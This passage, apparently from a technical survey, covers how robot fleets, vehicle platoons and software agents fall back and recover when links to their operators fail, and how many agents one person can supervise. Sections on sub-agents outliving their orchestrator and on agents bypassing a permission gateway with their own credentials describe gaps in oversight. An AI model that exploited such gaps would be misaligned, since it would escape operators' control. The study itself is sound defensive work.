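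Tong and colleagues report no test with a flickering link. They did most of their validation offline, on archived observations, and have not yet measured how well the local model performs. A flickering link would probably do little harm to this telescope, because software limits, electronic protection and mechanical stops check or restrict every command at every level. It might still delay the response to a solar flare, when the telescope should start taking an image every two seconds. The system logs the time of every change of level, so the operators could find out how often this happens. They also plan to run the system entirely on a local model, which would remove the external link. A vehicle that used the same switching rule would have none of these advantages.

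### When the fallback has the same fault

Some fallbacks rely on the equipment whose failure triggered them. If a drone loses its link because its main computer has crashed, a return-to-base program on that computer won't run. Simplex has this weakness too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the capable controller, and that safety depends on the simple controller and the monitor running correctly.

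Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, the controller runs on time, and it works despite every fault the designers have assumed. He and his colleagues planned to put the simple controller directly on a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system could not affect it. A cheaper remedy is a separate timer that restarts the computer when the monitor stops responding. But nothing controls the machine during the restart, so the restart time has to count towards Δ.

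Sensors are harder to separate, because both controllers may need the same ones. If an F-16's navigation unit gives the wrong attitude, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It is therefore designed not to attempt a recovery when a system it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection.

Where possible, it is better to have a fallback that doesn't need the missing information. Crenshaw worked on a laboratory testbed in which computers steered cars using a camera, and the cars sometimes collided. She changed the vision software to also report a confidence level for each car's position. When a car's position was too uncertain, the car stopped, which it could do without an exact position. In her trials, the new software reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time.

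### Fleets and operators

A fallback that is safe for one agent may be unsafe for many at once. Suppose 40 drones lose contact and return to the same landing pad, each with 15 minutes of battery left on arrival. If the pad can take one drone every 30 seconds, only about 30 can land in time, even though any one of the 40 could have landed safely alone. To prevent this, the operator can assign landing places before take-off or never have more drones in the air than the pad can receive. Robotaxi fleets and power grids have had correlated failures of this kind.

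People can also misread the current mode. An operator might see a stationary robot on the screen, assume that it has stopped in fallback mode, and send a technician into the aisle. If the robot is actually operating normally and only waiting for another robot to pass, it will soon start moving again. An operator can also think an agent is operating normally when it is in fallback mode, because the display shows the mode that the centre last ordered and the agent has since switched by itself.

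The display should show the mode the agent last reported and the age of that report. After a few seconds of silence, the displayed mode should change to "unknown". Auto GCAS signals to the pilot when a recovery begins and ends, but a remote operator may not receive such a signal during an outage. The technician should wait for a confirmed standstill, whatever the screen shows.

### Returning to normal operation

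Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of ending a fallback. An *unlatched* system returns to normal as soon as the condition that triggered the fallback disappears. A *latched* system stays in fallback until it meets a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular position, or approval from a person. Auto GCAS is latched, but it releases as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground, because the pilot needs control back quickly. An agent that can wait safely has less reason to return quickly. If a fault in the capable controller caused the switch, returning early will probably trigger another one.

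When the link comes back, the agent's situation and the centre's records may differ. During a ten-minute outage, a robot may have put down its shelf and moved to the end of the aisle, while the centre gave its job to another robot. The following sequence would bring them back together:

1. The agent stays in its fallback until the link has worked for a set time.
2. It reports its position, mode, load, remaining energy and any faults, together with the last order it carried out.
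3. The centre compares the report with its records and with anything that has changed nearby.
4. Both sides cancel all orders from before the reconnection.
5. The centre sends a new order with a new lease.
6. The agent checks that its fallback could still recover it after it starts moving, and then resumes work.

The fourth step prevents the agent from executing old commands. Suppose the centre orders a robot into aisle 4 just as the link fails, and the network stores the message. The centre then gives up on the robot and lets a technician into the aisle. Five minutes later, the link returns, the network delivers the order, and the robot drives in. An expiry time on each order would prevent this if the clocks agree closely enough. The agent can also choose a new session number whenever it reconnects and accept only orders that include it. This works without a clock because an order from before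 the outage cannot contain the new number. The agent should still obey an old stop command wherever stopping is safe.

A command can also be out of date even if it arrived on time. Zheng and colleagues describe a system that keeps following the pilot's last commands when the radio link fails, changing them only as much as necessary to keep the vehicle inside a permitted area. But the pilot may have given those commands for a situation that no longer exists. They should lapse when the pilot reconnects, if not sooner.

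An outage may also leave two controllers in charge. If a backup centre loses contact with the main one, it may take over although the main centre is still working. One centre then sends a robot forwards while the other sends it back. Engineers can give each takeover a higher number than the last, attach that number to the centre's orders, and have agents reject any order with a lower number than the highest they have seen. Once a robot has received an order marked 8 from the backup centre, it ignores orders marked 7 from the main centre.

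The number protects a robot only after that robot has received a message from the new centre. Until then, two robots carrying the same beam could obey different centres, so the backup must wait for the old leases to expire before giving commands. Two backups could also choose the same number, unless each number has to be approved by a majority of a group of at least three computers.

The same conflict can arise on board, between the normal controller and the fallback. If one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the agent straight into it. Jäger and colleagues mention this cancellation as a difficulty for designs that blend two controllers. A single switch that connects only one controller to the motors at a time avoids the problem.

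The operator should also stagger the reconnections. Suppose 1,000 agents try to reconnect in the same second, the centre can process 50 requests a second, and each agent retries if it has not connected within five seconds. Only 250 get through before the others send their requests again. If the centre keeps working through the abandoned requests, it can become so overloaded that agents it has already reconnected miss their heartbeats and return to their fallbacks. If each agent instead waits for a random time of up to a minute before its first attempt, about 17 requests arrive each second, well within the centre's capacity.

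The number of operators may limit the speed of a restart more than computing capacity does. If someone has to check each agent for 30 seconds before it moves, 20 operators need 25 minutes for 1,000 agents. They should begin with agents that are blocking junctions or running out of energy. It also makes sense to restart a small group first and watch it for a few minutes, because the cause of the outage may still be present.

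## Trials of robot teams and software agents with poor links

A proof shows that a design works if the link behaves as assumed. To see what happens on bad links, researchers have also delayed messages, cut connections or sent robots where radio barely reaches. Some of these trials measured safety, for example by tracking the distance between vehicles, while others measured only how much of a task the agents completed.

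### Vehicle platoons

In a platoon, automated vehicles follow each other closely in a line. No central operator steers them, but how closely they can safely follow depends on a radio link. With ordinary adaptive cruise control, a vehicle measures the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead with its own sensors. With cooperative adaptive cruise control, it also receives data by radio from vehicles further ahead, so it can react to their braking sooner and follow more closely.

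Engineers usually express the gap between vehicles as a *time headway*, the time a vehicle needs to cover the gap at its present speed. Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation*, tested a platoon of four model vehicles at 1:10 scale. Each vehicle took about 1.2 seconds to adapt when the one ahead changed speed, so it needed a headway of 1.2 seconds when it used only its own sensors. With radio, the target headway was 0.8 seconds. At 25 metres per second, these headways would mean gaps of 30 and 20 metres, plus a small fixed distance, though full-size cars would have different response times.

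The radio helps because a vehicle can respond to the two vehicles ahead of it instead of one. In this design, its own headway and that of the vehicle in front must together cover its response time plus the message delay. Two headways of 0.8 seconds total 1.6 seconds, which is enough for a delay of 0.4 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.6 seconds, the largest value the design allows for, the last vehicle has to increase its headway to 1.0 second.

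Böhm and colleagues added artificial delays in two steps. The vehicles kept their distances after the first increase, but the last vehicle dropped back after the second and closed up again when the delay fell. The second follower could keep its headway throughout because the vehicle in front of it was already following at 1.3 seconds. The researchers measured speeds and gaps, which bear on safety, but they varied only the delay and did not test a complete outage.

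The design guarantees that vehicles won't collide only once the gaps have settled at a constant delay. Böhm and colleagues leave the transition between gaps to future work, although this is when an outage is most dangerous. Suppose a car is following 20 metres behind another at 25 metres per second when the radio fails, and it now needs a gap of 30 metres. If it drives 1 metre per second slower than the car ahead, it takes about ten seconds to open the gap, and the car ahead may brake hard during that time. Slowing down faster would shorten the transition but make the vehicles behind brake too.

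Adapting the gap also requires communication. A vehicle that changes its headway has to notify all the vehicles behind it, because their settings depend on its own. They won't receive this message if the radio has failed along the whole platoon. The vehicles also need a rule for telling a lasting change in delay from brief jitter, which Böhm and colleagues have yet to develop. According to Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann, communication errors in platoons are usually transient, so a vehicle may declare a link failed too early, then open and close a gap unnecessarily.

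In 2015, Jeroen Ploeg and colleagues proposed a transitional "degraded" mode that keeps a vehicle from falling all the way back to ordinary cruise control. In this mode, the vehicle uses its own sensors to estimate the acceleration it no longer receives by radio. *Fault tolerancy in cooperative adaptive cruise control* describes an algorithm that continually recalculates a safe distance from whatever sensor data are available. With both approaches, the required gap depends on how much information the vehicle has lost.

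Many platoon studies report *string stability*, which means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next. Böhm and colleagues point out that string stability is not enough to prevent collisions. A follower that slows down less sharply than the vehicle ahead passes on a smaller disturbance, but the gap between them shrinks for as long as the follower is faster.

### Robots underground

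The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a three-year competition run by the American defence research agency, tested robot teams where rock and bends block radio signals. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the final of September 2021, in which eight teams competed on a physical course. Each team had 60 minutes to find as many of 40 objects as it could, including mannequins, backpacks and a gas-filled room. Only one person, the supervisor, could manage the robots during a run. A team earned a point for each report that identified an object correctly and placed it within 5 metres of its true position.

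The teams left most of the work that needs quick or frequent decisions to their robots, which typically mapped their surroundings, chose where to explore next, planned routes around obstacles and looked for objects. The supervisor of CERBERUS, the winning team, gave high-level commands to a group of walking and flying robots. Team CSIRO Data61's robots sent detections to the supervisor, who reviewed them before submitting a report. Leaving this decision to a person was sensible because each team had a limited number of reports and a delay of a few minutes usually did no harm. Coordinated Robotics delegated less, and its supervisor sometimes drove robots through narrow passages by hand, which requires a working link.

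Several teams extended the link by having their robots drop small radio relays along the way. The CERBERUS walking robots carried these relays, and a tethered rover served as a communication hub. In the earlier rounds, according to *CERBERUS* (2022), a rover carried a high-gain antenna connected to the base station. Team Explorer's robots used distance, line of sight and signal strength, or a prediction of radio coverage, to decide where to drop a relay. CTU-CRAS-NORLAB combined three radio systems with different ranges and bandwidths. Team MARBLE chose a network that prioritized reconnecting quickly.

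A robot that communicates through a chain of relays loses its link if any one of them fails. If there are five relays and each works 98% of the time, independently of the others, the robot has a link only about 90% of the time. Losing the relay nearest the entrance can cut off every robot beyond it.

A robot may also have to return within range before its discoveries are useful. If it finds a backpack in the 55th minute, 200 metres beyond the last relay, it needs almost seven minutes to walk back at half a metre per second, so its report arrives too late to score. A robot that turned round earlier would explore less but could report more of what it found.

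The final showed that one person can run a useful search with robots that are often out of contact. But it was a competition in which each team brought different robots, software and radios, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of the link. The scores also measured task completion, not safety. If a robot fell down a shaft, its team lost only what that robot might have found later. In a collapsed mine with survivors and rescuers inside, a robot that keeps exploring without supervision could hurt someone or block the way out.

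### Recovery in newer robot fleets

*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a fleet should recover when a robot runs into trouble. The robot first tries to solve the problem itself, within a limit on time and number of attempts. If that fails, it asks another robot for help, then the fleet's software, and finally a person. This order suits a poor link because the robot turns to distant help last. During an outage, though, it may use up its own attempts and be unable to reach any other help, so it still needs a fallback.

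In this design, a person can revoke one robot's authority to make requests of another, but the change takes effect only at the next request and does not interrupt an action already under way. A robot that has just begun to carry a package 200 metres at 1 metre per second could continue for more than three minutes after the revocation. Qin and colleagues treat the power to pre-empt a robot's work as a separate, exceptional form of authority, so an operator who wants an emergency stop has to provide for one explicitly.

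Qin and colleagues compared their design with systems that divide each robot into several software agents. They report that their design contained recovery better and had fewer authority conflicts and policy violations. These results concern who was in charge of what and provide little evidence about stopping distances or collisions on a degraded link.

Very small devices often cannot run a capable AI model. Rüb and Gerhards (2026), in *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge*, propose that such a device send difficult decisions to a model in the cloud, which adds 100 to 500 milliseconds per round trip. Simple safety rules, such as stopping a motor when its vibration passes a threshold, stay on the device and continue to work if the connection fails. Rüb and Gerhards analyse the design's trade-offs but have not tested it experimentally.

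### An experiment with software gateways

Software agents that pay invoices, change customer records or install new programs may work for an hour from a copy of the rules that has become outdated. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, suggests that agents should only submit proposals. A central service checks each proposal against the current rules and facts, and only this service can carry it out. An agent that loses contact with the service can continue to calculate but cannot affect anything outside.

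Salas tested a fallback for organisations that can't send every action through a central service, for example because their agents must keep working while disconnected. It used three *gateways*, programs close to the agents that allow or refuse their actions. Each gateway held a lease and used a local copy of the rules. The leases and rules came from a *control plane* of three computers running etcd, a database that accepts a change only if a majority of its members agree.

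The gateways needed protection mainly when the rules changed. Each new version took effect at a set time, but a gateway could use it only after receiving it. Around the changeover, the gateways held back the actions that the new version affected. Every action carried a unique identifier, so a repeated request could not make the same payment twice. A separate clock, which the gateways could not read, recorded the actual time of each event.

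With clocks inside their declared error limits and the control plane working, the gateways carried out 60 actions in 16 runs. None was out of date, too early or duplicated, and none bypassed the required checks. After a partition, the system recovered in 44 milliseconds. When the rules changed, the gateways worked from different versions for 174 milliseconds, below the limit of 385. These results are encouraging, but 60 actions are few. They were not independent random trials, and even if they had been, 60 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 5%.

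**Clock-error tests.** Salas then gave a gateway a clock whose error exceeded the declared limit. The original test was inconclusive because it recorded when the gateway responded, not when the action took effect. In a later test that timed the action, a gateway that relied on time alone acted 25.6 milliseconds before the new rules came into force. A gateway with the full set of protections refused the same proposal because it had not yet received the new version. According to Salas, this doesn't show whether those protections would also have worked after the gateway received the version, or whether the lease contributed to the refusal.

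With an ordinary lease, a fast clock on the agent only causes needless stops. But if a permission begins at a set time, a fast clock makes the agent act too soon. An operator who uses clocks both to start and to end permissions therefore has to guard against both fast and slow clocks.

When the control plane lost two of its three members, it no longer had a majority, and the remaining member could not approve changes alone. The gateways allowed no prohibited actions, so the system stayed safe. But it took 545 milliseconds to recover, longer than the 500-millisecond limit Salas had set before the test, so he counts this as a failure to resume work in time.

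The whole experiment ran as local processes, without the long and irregular delays of a wide-area network. It measured safety and recovery separately, which few of the robot trials did. Salas concludes that organisations should use the central service wherever every action can pass through it, and give gateways only the authority they need to work without it.

### Sub-agents that outlive their orchestrator

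A software agent often acts as a central controller itself. As an *orchestrator*, it divides a task among sub-agents, starts them and collects their results. If it crashes or someone shuts it down, the sub-agents may continue without supervision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that the orchestrator pass a shutdown on to its sub-agents, that each sub-agent have a limited lifetime, and that the platform cap the number of sub-agents and the resources they use.

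These measures differ in how much they depend on the orchestrator. Passing on a shutdown works like a stop command, so it fails if the orchestrator crashes before sending the message or if the link is down. A lifetime stops a sub-agent without any message, like a lease that nobody renews. A cap limits how many sub-agents can run unsupervised but doesn't stop any of them.

| Measure | What happens if the orchestrator vanishes without warning | State of the evidence |
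|---|---|---|
| Passing on a shutdown | Sub-agents receive no signal and carry on | Reid and colleagues recommend it without reporting a test |
| Limited lifetime | Sub-agents stop when the time is up, if the timer still works | Reid and colleagues report no test, but at least one assistant has such a limit |
| Cap on numbers | Existing sub-agents carry on, and the cap limits new ones if the platform still enforces it | Reid and colleagues report no test, but some research systems have such caps |

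The voice assistant in *AnovaX* (2026) gives every sub-agent a time limit. Every 500 milliseconds, a checker marks any running sub-agent that has exceeded its limit as killed, so a sub-agent with a ten-second limit could run for about 10.5 seconds. The checker is a thread in a larger program and stops working if that program freezes. Killing a sub-agent also can't recall an email it has already sent.

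*ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a research system that can start up to 16 sub-agents per question and works within a fixed time budget. Its orchestrator stops waiting if all the tasks it is waiting for have been silent for 300 seconds, but this does not by itself end those tasks. At the end, the surrounding program signals a shutdown and waits for its workers to finish.

By default, the framework in *EffGen* (2026) allows three levels of sub-agents and up to five at a time, and it frees their memory when they finish. Designers should apply the cap on simultaneous sub-agents to the whole system, because three levels would allow 155 sub-agents if each agent could start five others.

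*Prime Agent* (2026) describes a system designed to keep sessions running when the user's program disconnects. Messages wait in a queue until their recipient becomes active again. This is convenient for a user who starts a long calculation and then closes their laptop. But a user can't stop the agent by closing the program, and a queued instruction may be out of date by the time the agent reads it.

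Even a working orchestrator may have to wait before it can intervene. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) considers systems in which an orchestrator can change a sub-agent's instructions only after its run ends. If the run lasts H minutes and a problem arises after τ minutes, the correction comes at least H − τ minutes later. In a ten-minute run that goes wrong after two minutes, the sub-agent spends eight minutes on the wrong work. Shorter runs reduce this delay, but some tasks need runs of a minimum length. The paper proposes letting the sub-agent ask for help during its run, which works only if the sub-agent notices the problem and can reach the orchestrator.

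Reid and colleagues also argue that withdrawing a permission during a long task must interrupt the agent, because a check at the start is not enough. The robot design by Qin and colleagues instead lets the current action finish. That makes sense for a robot carrying a heavy load on a staircase, but it is harder to justify for a program copying confidential files one by one.

Including a control in a working program is weaker evidence that it works than testing it under failure. A direct test would kill the orchestrator at random moments, count the surviving sub-agents and record what they do before they stop. Salas's experiment is the closest to this, but it tested leases on gateways rather than lifetimes on sub-agents.

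### Refusing an action and stopping a machine

A gateway can often refuse a software action before it has any effect. If it blocks an invoice payment, the agent can submit the invoice again later. But refusing a command doesn't stop a robot that is already moving, perhaps with a load, so somebody has to bring it to a safe state. Salas's system took 545 milliseconds to recover, which would hardly matter for an invoice, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 7.6 metres in that time.

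Refusing also makes lost acknowledgements less harmful. Suppose the central service approves a payment but its reply gets lost. The agent can resend the request with the same identifier as often as needed, and the service will return its original decision without paying twice. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) similarly recommends that, after an interruption, a system check with the service that executes the work before resubmitting anything. Otherwise, a lost confirmation could cause the system to repeat an experiment that has already used up a rare sample.

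This advantage depends on every action passing through the gateway. In another of Salas's tests, agents sent 18 actions through the gateway and used their own passwords to carry out eight more directly. The gateway's records showed none of those eight. A comparison with an independent log revealed all of them within 61 to 130 milliseconds, but they had already taken effect.

Some software actions are as hard to reverse as a collision. An agent that sends medical records to the wrong address can't get them back, and one that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it unusable. As with a vehicle, the designer has to find a safe state for these cases, for example by having the agent finish the current change or restore the previous version before stopping.

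### What independent packet loss leaves out

Many simulations drop each message at random with the same probability, but a robot exploring a tunnel can lose every message for minutes at a time. Suppose the robot sends ten messages a second for an hour and loses 10% of them. If the losses are independent, the longest gap will probably be about half a second. If the robot instead loses contact once, when it goes round a corner, the same 10% loss is a single six-minute outage. A fallback that starts after two seconds of silence would almost never run in the simulation, so the simulation could not reveal a fault in it.

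In the tunnel, the robot's own movements cause the outage and also take it furthest from help. Dust or smoke may blind its camera there too. Assuming independent loss also means assuming that the number of agents using the link doesn't affect it. According to *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints* (2018), communication failures are more likely when more vehicles within range are transmitting, and they also depend on the surrounding traffic. A platoon may therefore have its worst link in dense traffic, where a vehicle has the least room to drop back.

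Tests that drop messages at random also leave the central orchestrator running. In a real outage, it may have crashed, its records may be incomplete, or old messages may arrive after it restarts. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing such faults, including missing sub-agents, delayed or contradictory responses and damaged messages, and measuring whether the whole system contains the fault or makes it worse. For a platoon, an equivalent test would cut every radio just as the leading vehicle brakes and record the smallest gap between any two vehicles until they have all stopped.

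## Experiments with people who supervise many agents

Tests that cut the radios show what the machines do, but an override also needs a person who can cope with delayed information. Researchers have studied how people handle such delays since the 1960s. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) timed people doing a simple task with a remote manipulator. Under certain circumstances, the researchers could predict how long the task would take with a delay from measurements that did not depend on the delay.

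In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) then studied simple and complex tasks. Most operators spontaneously adopted the *move-and-wait* strategy already described for a mechanical hand on the Moon, pausing after each movement until the picture caught up.

This takes longer when an operator can do less between waits, so delay slows precise work the most. Suppose a task takes 10 seconds without delay, and the picture shows each movement 2.6 seconds late, as it would from the Moon. An operator who divides the task into five movements waits five times and finishes in 23 seconds. If the work is delicate and needs ten movements, it takes 36 seconds.

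Move-and-wait is safe because the mechanical hand stays still during each wait. A remote driver could use it to edge a stopped robotaxi past a parked lorry. It doesn't work in moving traffic, because a car at 50 km/h travels 36 metres in 2.6 seconds.

### Leaving a swarm alone

A robot swarm keeps changing while its operator waits, which sometimes helps. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), people steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre area containing 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay together.

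When the operator ordered a new direction, each robot misread it by a random amount. Each robot then repeatedly adjusted its course to the average of its own and its neighbours', until connected robots all moved the same way. Every new order made their courses differ again, so an operator who kept correcting the swarm could break it up. Walker and colleagues call the possible benefit of leaving a swarm alone after a command *neglect benevolence*. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* formally defines the idea.

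Each participant searched under three conditions. In the connectivity column, a higher number means a better connected swarm.

| Condition | Targets found | Commands given | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 | 0.084 |
| 10 seconds' delay in each direction | 16.7 | 17.8 | 0.111 |
| The same delay with a predictive display | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

With the delay, people gave fewer commands and found significantly fewer targets, though the swarm held together better. An operator with a fast link can get the same cohesion by choosing to wait, and can still step in if something goes wrong.

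The predictive display showed where each robot would be up to 20 seconds later if it kept its direction and speed. With the display, the number of targets no longer differed significantly from the number without delay, although a small difference might not show up among 21 people. The display could not have warned of anything missing from the last picture, such as a technician who had just walked into the area.

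Neglect benevolence is a reason to delay a change of direction, but not to delay a stop command. According to *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, a swarm's supervisor needs to understand the swarm's present state and predict the effect of a command. An outage cuts off the information needed to understand the present state, so the supervisor can only guess what a command will do.

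### How many agents one person can supervise

An operator with several independent agents has to divide their attention. *Fan-out* is the number of agents one person can supervise without leaving any of them waiting. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich, Jacob Crandall and others developed a simple estimate of it for ground robots. Let the neglect time NT be how long an agent can work alone before its performance drops too far, and the interaction time IT be how long a person needs to put it right. Then

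fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

An operator can supervise 11 agents if each works alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help, because the operator can help the other ten while the first works alone.

This assumes that the agents conveniently take turns. In practice, two may need help at once, or the operator may not notice that one is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add the waiting time WT:

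fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

An average wait of one minute reduces the fan-out in the example from 11 to 6. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could actually control.

They measured the waiting times in a simulated mission against air defences, in which each participant supervised four drones. Three people used each of four versions of the software:

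- The first version listed the drones' schedules in a text table.
- The second showed them on a graphical timeline.
- The third also predicted busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them.
- The fourth used the timeline and armed and fired the weapons automatically, unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

Cummings and Mitchell recorded an average of 264 seconds in which a drone waited because the operator had not noticed it needed attention, but only 35 seconds in which a drone waited because the operator was busy with another. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, even with the time operators spent solving problems included in the total.

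When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into the formula, the estimated capacity fell by 36% even with automatic arming and firing, and by up to 67% with other versions of the software. People who received recommendations struggled most. They became so absorbed in resolving the busy periods the software predicted that they lost track of what the drones were currently doing.

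A fleet operator can shorten a queue by hiring more staff. Unnoticed problems are harder to fix, especially if the agent itself doesn't detect that it needs help.

### A surge of requests on a perfect link

Fan-out can also fall sharply when agents ask for help more often. Suppose 50 operators supervise 2,000 vehicles, or 40 each, and each request takes 30 seconds. Together, the operators can handle 100 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each vehicle asks for help about once an hour, which adds up to about 33 requests a minute and keeps each operator busy a third of the time. The simple formula gives a fan-out of 121, about three times the number of vehicles each operator has.

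Then the traffic lights fail across the city, and each vehicle needs help after every ten minutes of driving. The fan-out falls to 21. At first, the fleet makes 200 requests a minute, twice what the operators can handle, so the queue grows. About 630 vehicles are standing still after ten minutes and 950 after half an hour.

The queue eventually stops growing, because a stationary vehicle makes no new requests. When only 1,000 vehicles are moving, they make 100 requests a minute, which is as many as the operators can handle. The other 1,000 are stopped for about ten minutes each and spend nearly all of that time waiting in the queue.

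| Situation | Requests handled per minute | Vehicles standing still | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 33 | 17 | 30 seconds |
| Surge | 100 | 1,000 | 10 minutes |
| Surge, with 75 operators | 150 | 500 | 3.3 minutes |
| Surge, with 60 seconds per request | 50 | 1,500 | 30 minutes |

The last row matters because unfamiliar situations probably take longer to understand. If each request takes a minute instead of half a minute, three quarters of the fleet stops. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, and in a surge the operators are busy all the time.

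The company would need at least 95 operators to serve all 2,000 vehicles without a queue, or about 136 if each is to be busy only 70% of the time. Most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. If the lights come back on and requests fall back to one per vehicle per hour, the 50 operators still need about 13 minutes to clear the backlog.

Every message in this example arrives instantly, so no lease expires and each operator can stop any vehicle they look at. But half the fleet is still waiting for a decision. Waymo's robotaxis had a real backlog like this on a smaller scale. A vehicle blocking a fire station may be 950th in line unless the software can recognise the emergency and move its request to the front.

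### One person and a hundred robots

An operator can get round these limits by giving one instruction to many agents. DARPA's OFFSET programme tested this with swarms of small ground robots and drones at military training sites built to resemble towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude emphatically that one person can.

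One study examined the final exercise of DARPA's OFFSET swarm program, held in November 2021. The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a building with no view of the vehicles. On the main test days, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), the CCAST team had designed its system for a single operator with up to 250 vehicles.

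The commander rarely had to deal with vehicles one at a time. The team wrote a mission plan beforehand, and the commander released it in stages. The commander could also point to a building and order a search, and software would choose suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes, and the drones flew back by themselves when they finished. This autonomy also helped because vehicles lost contact whenever something blocked their line of sight to the base station.

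Adams and colleagues used body sensors and microphones to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates were in the overload range, or about half an hour in total. However, problems with the measurements make this result less reassuring. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took visual workload from a model of a different task, even though a commander watching a hundred robots in virtual reality probably relies mostly on sight. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, so they replaced its bad readings with random values based on the good ones.

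The commander also had a lot of help from team members who watched for safety hazards in the field, changed batteries and managed the vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that split the work among five roles. A separate operator, rather than the commander, turned the plan into instructions for the swarm, and a "swarm health engineer" monitored the network and the individual robots. The health engineer would probably be the first to notice an outage.

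The exercises show that one well-supported person can direct a large swarm through a mission, but they provide little evidence that this person could spot one robot in a hundred about to hit someone and stop it in time.

### Controllers and aircraft that nobody can steer

When a central operator can't redirect an agent, it may still be able to move everyone else out of the way. Air traffic controllers would have to do this if an unmanned aircraft lost its control link near an airport. Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2019) tested the idea for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*.

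Controllers worked in pairs, one on arrivals and one on departures, in simulated airspace around Oakland. When an aircraft lost its link, it broadcast a special code and followed a route already in the controllers' published procedures. Depending on the scenario, it continued to its destination, returned to its departure airport, or diverted to another. It then landed by itself.

The controllers rated their workload from 1 to 10 every three minutes. The average rating was 5.2 just after an aircraft without a link entered their sector and 3.9 otherwise. They also rated the procedures as effective. Thompson and colleagues conclude that published routes are a viable way to tell controllers what such an aircraft will do.

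The hardest case was an out-of-date fallback. An aircraft filed a route based on the forecast wind, then lost its link. The wind changed, the airport reversed its direction of operation, and the aircraft came in against the flow of traffic. An average of 19.9 aircraft took off in these scenarios, compared with 26.6 when the aircraft without a link could continue with the other arrivals. The controllers probably held planes on the ground to keep the runway clear. They rated the safety of these scenarios at 7.1 out of 10, compared with 9.0 when the aircraft could continue with the other arrivals.

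Some aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. In scenarios where an aircraft lost its link after take-off, this happened eight times when it returned directly and five times when it first flew one holding turn, which gave the controllers more time to prepare. These numbers are too small for a statistical test, and the controllers felt slightly more time pressure with the holding turn.

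The simulation was also less severe than a full outage, because the pilot on the ground could still talk to the controllers, every aircraft followed its procedure exactly, and no more than two aircraft lost their links in the same scenario.

### Coming back after a gap

Operators who regain contact after an outage must first work out what has happened. Psychologists divide *situation awareness* into perceiving what is there, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. An operator whose screen has been blank for six minutes needs to rebuild all three for every agent.

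Cummings and Mitchell call this *cognitive reorientation*. It also happens without an outage, whenever an operator switches from one agent to another. They could not measure it separately, because their software recorded when people selected a drone but not when they understood its situation.

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that good automation makes it harder for people to step in when they're needed. The machine takes over the routine work that would have kept them in practice and leaves them the rare cases its designers couldn't automate. Those cases need more skill than the routine work did, but operators now have fewer chances to maintain that skill. So the more reliable a fleet is, the more its operators need to practise in simulators.

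Cummings and Mitchell's results support part of this argument. People failed to notice problems even when the software did most of the work, as one would expect of complacent operators. But in the harder session, people with automatic arming and firing lost significantly less time to unnoticed problems than people who received recommendations. The worst lapses came from operators who were busy with the wrong thing rather than idle. The experiment had only three people per version, and its 30-minute sessions couldn't show whether skills fade over months.

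One response to Bainbridge is to automate the rare cases too, but designers can automate only the cases they have thought of. Another is to leave operators some routine decisions so that they stay involved, but this uses operator capacity that the fleet may need in a surge and makes the vehicles depend on the link more often.

The number of agents may also change suddenly, for example when a colleague's workstation fails and their agents appear on someone else's screen. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. In each clip, one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate their own workload.

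People tended to report an equal or higher workload after the swarm shrank by two drones between clips, and an equal or lower one after it grew by two, compared with when its size stayed the same. With changes of eight or more drones, these differences in workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. An operator taking over another's agents might therefore do better to receive them a few at a time, if the agents can wait safely.

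Hunt and colleagues note that software can do most monitoring of this kind. Operators would then spend more of their time solving unfamiliar problems, and the experiment doesn't show how well people do that.

### Who took part

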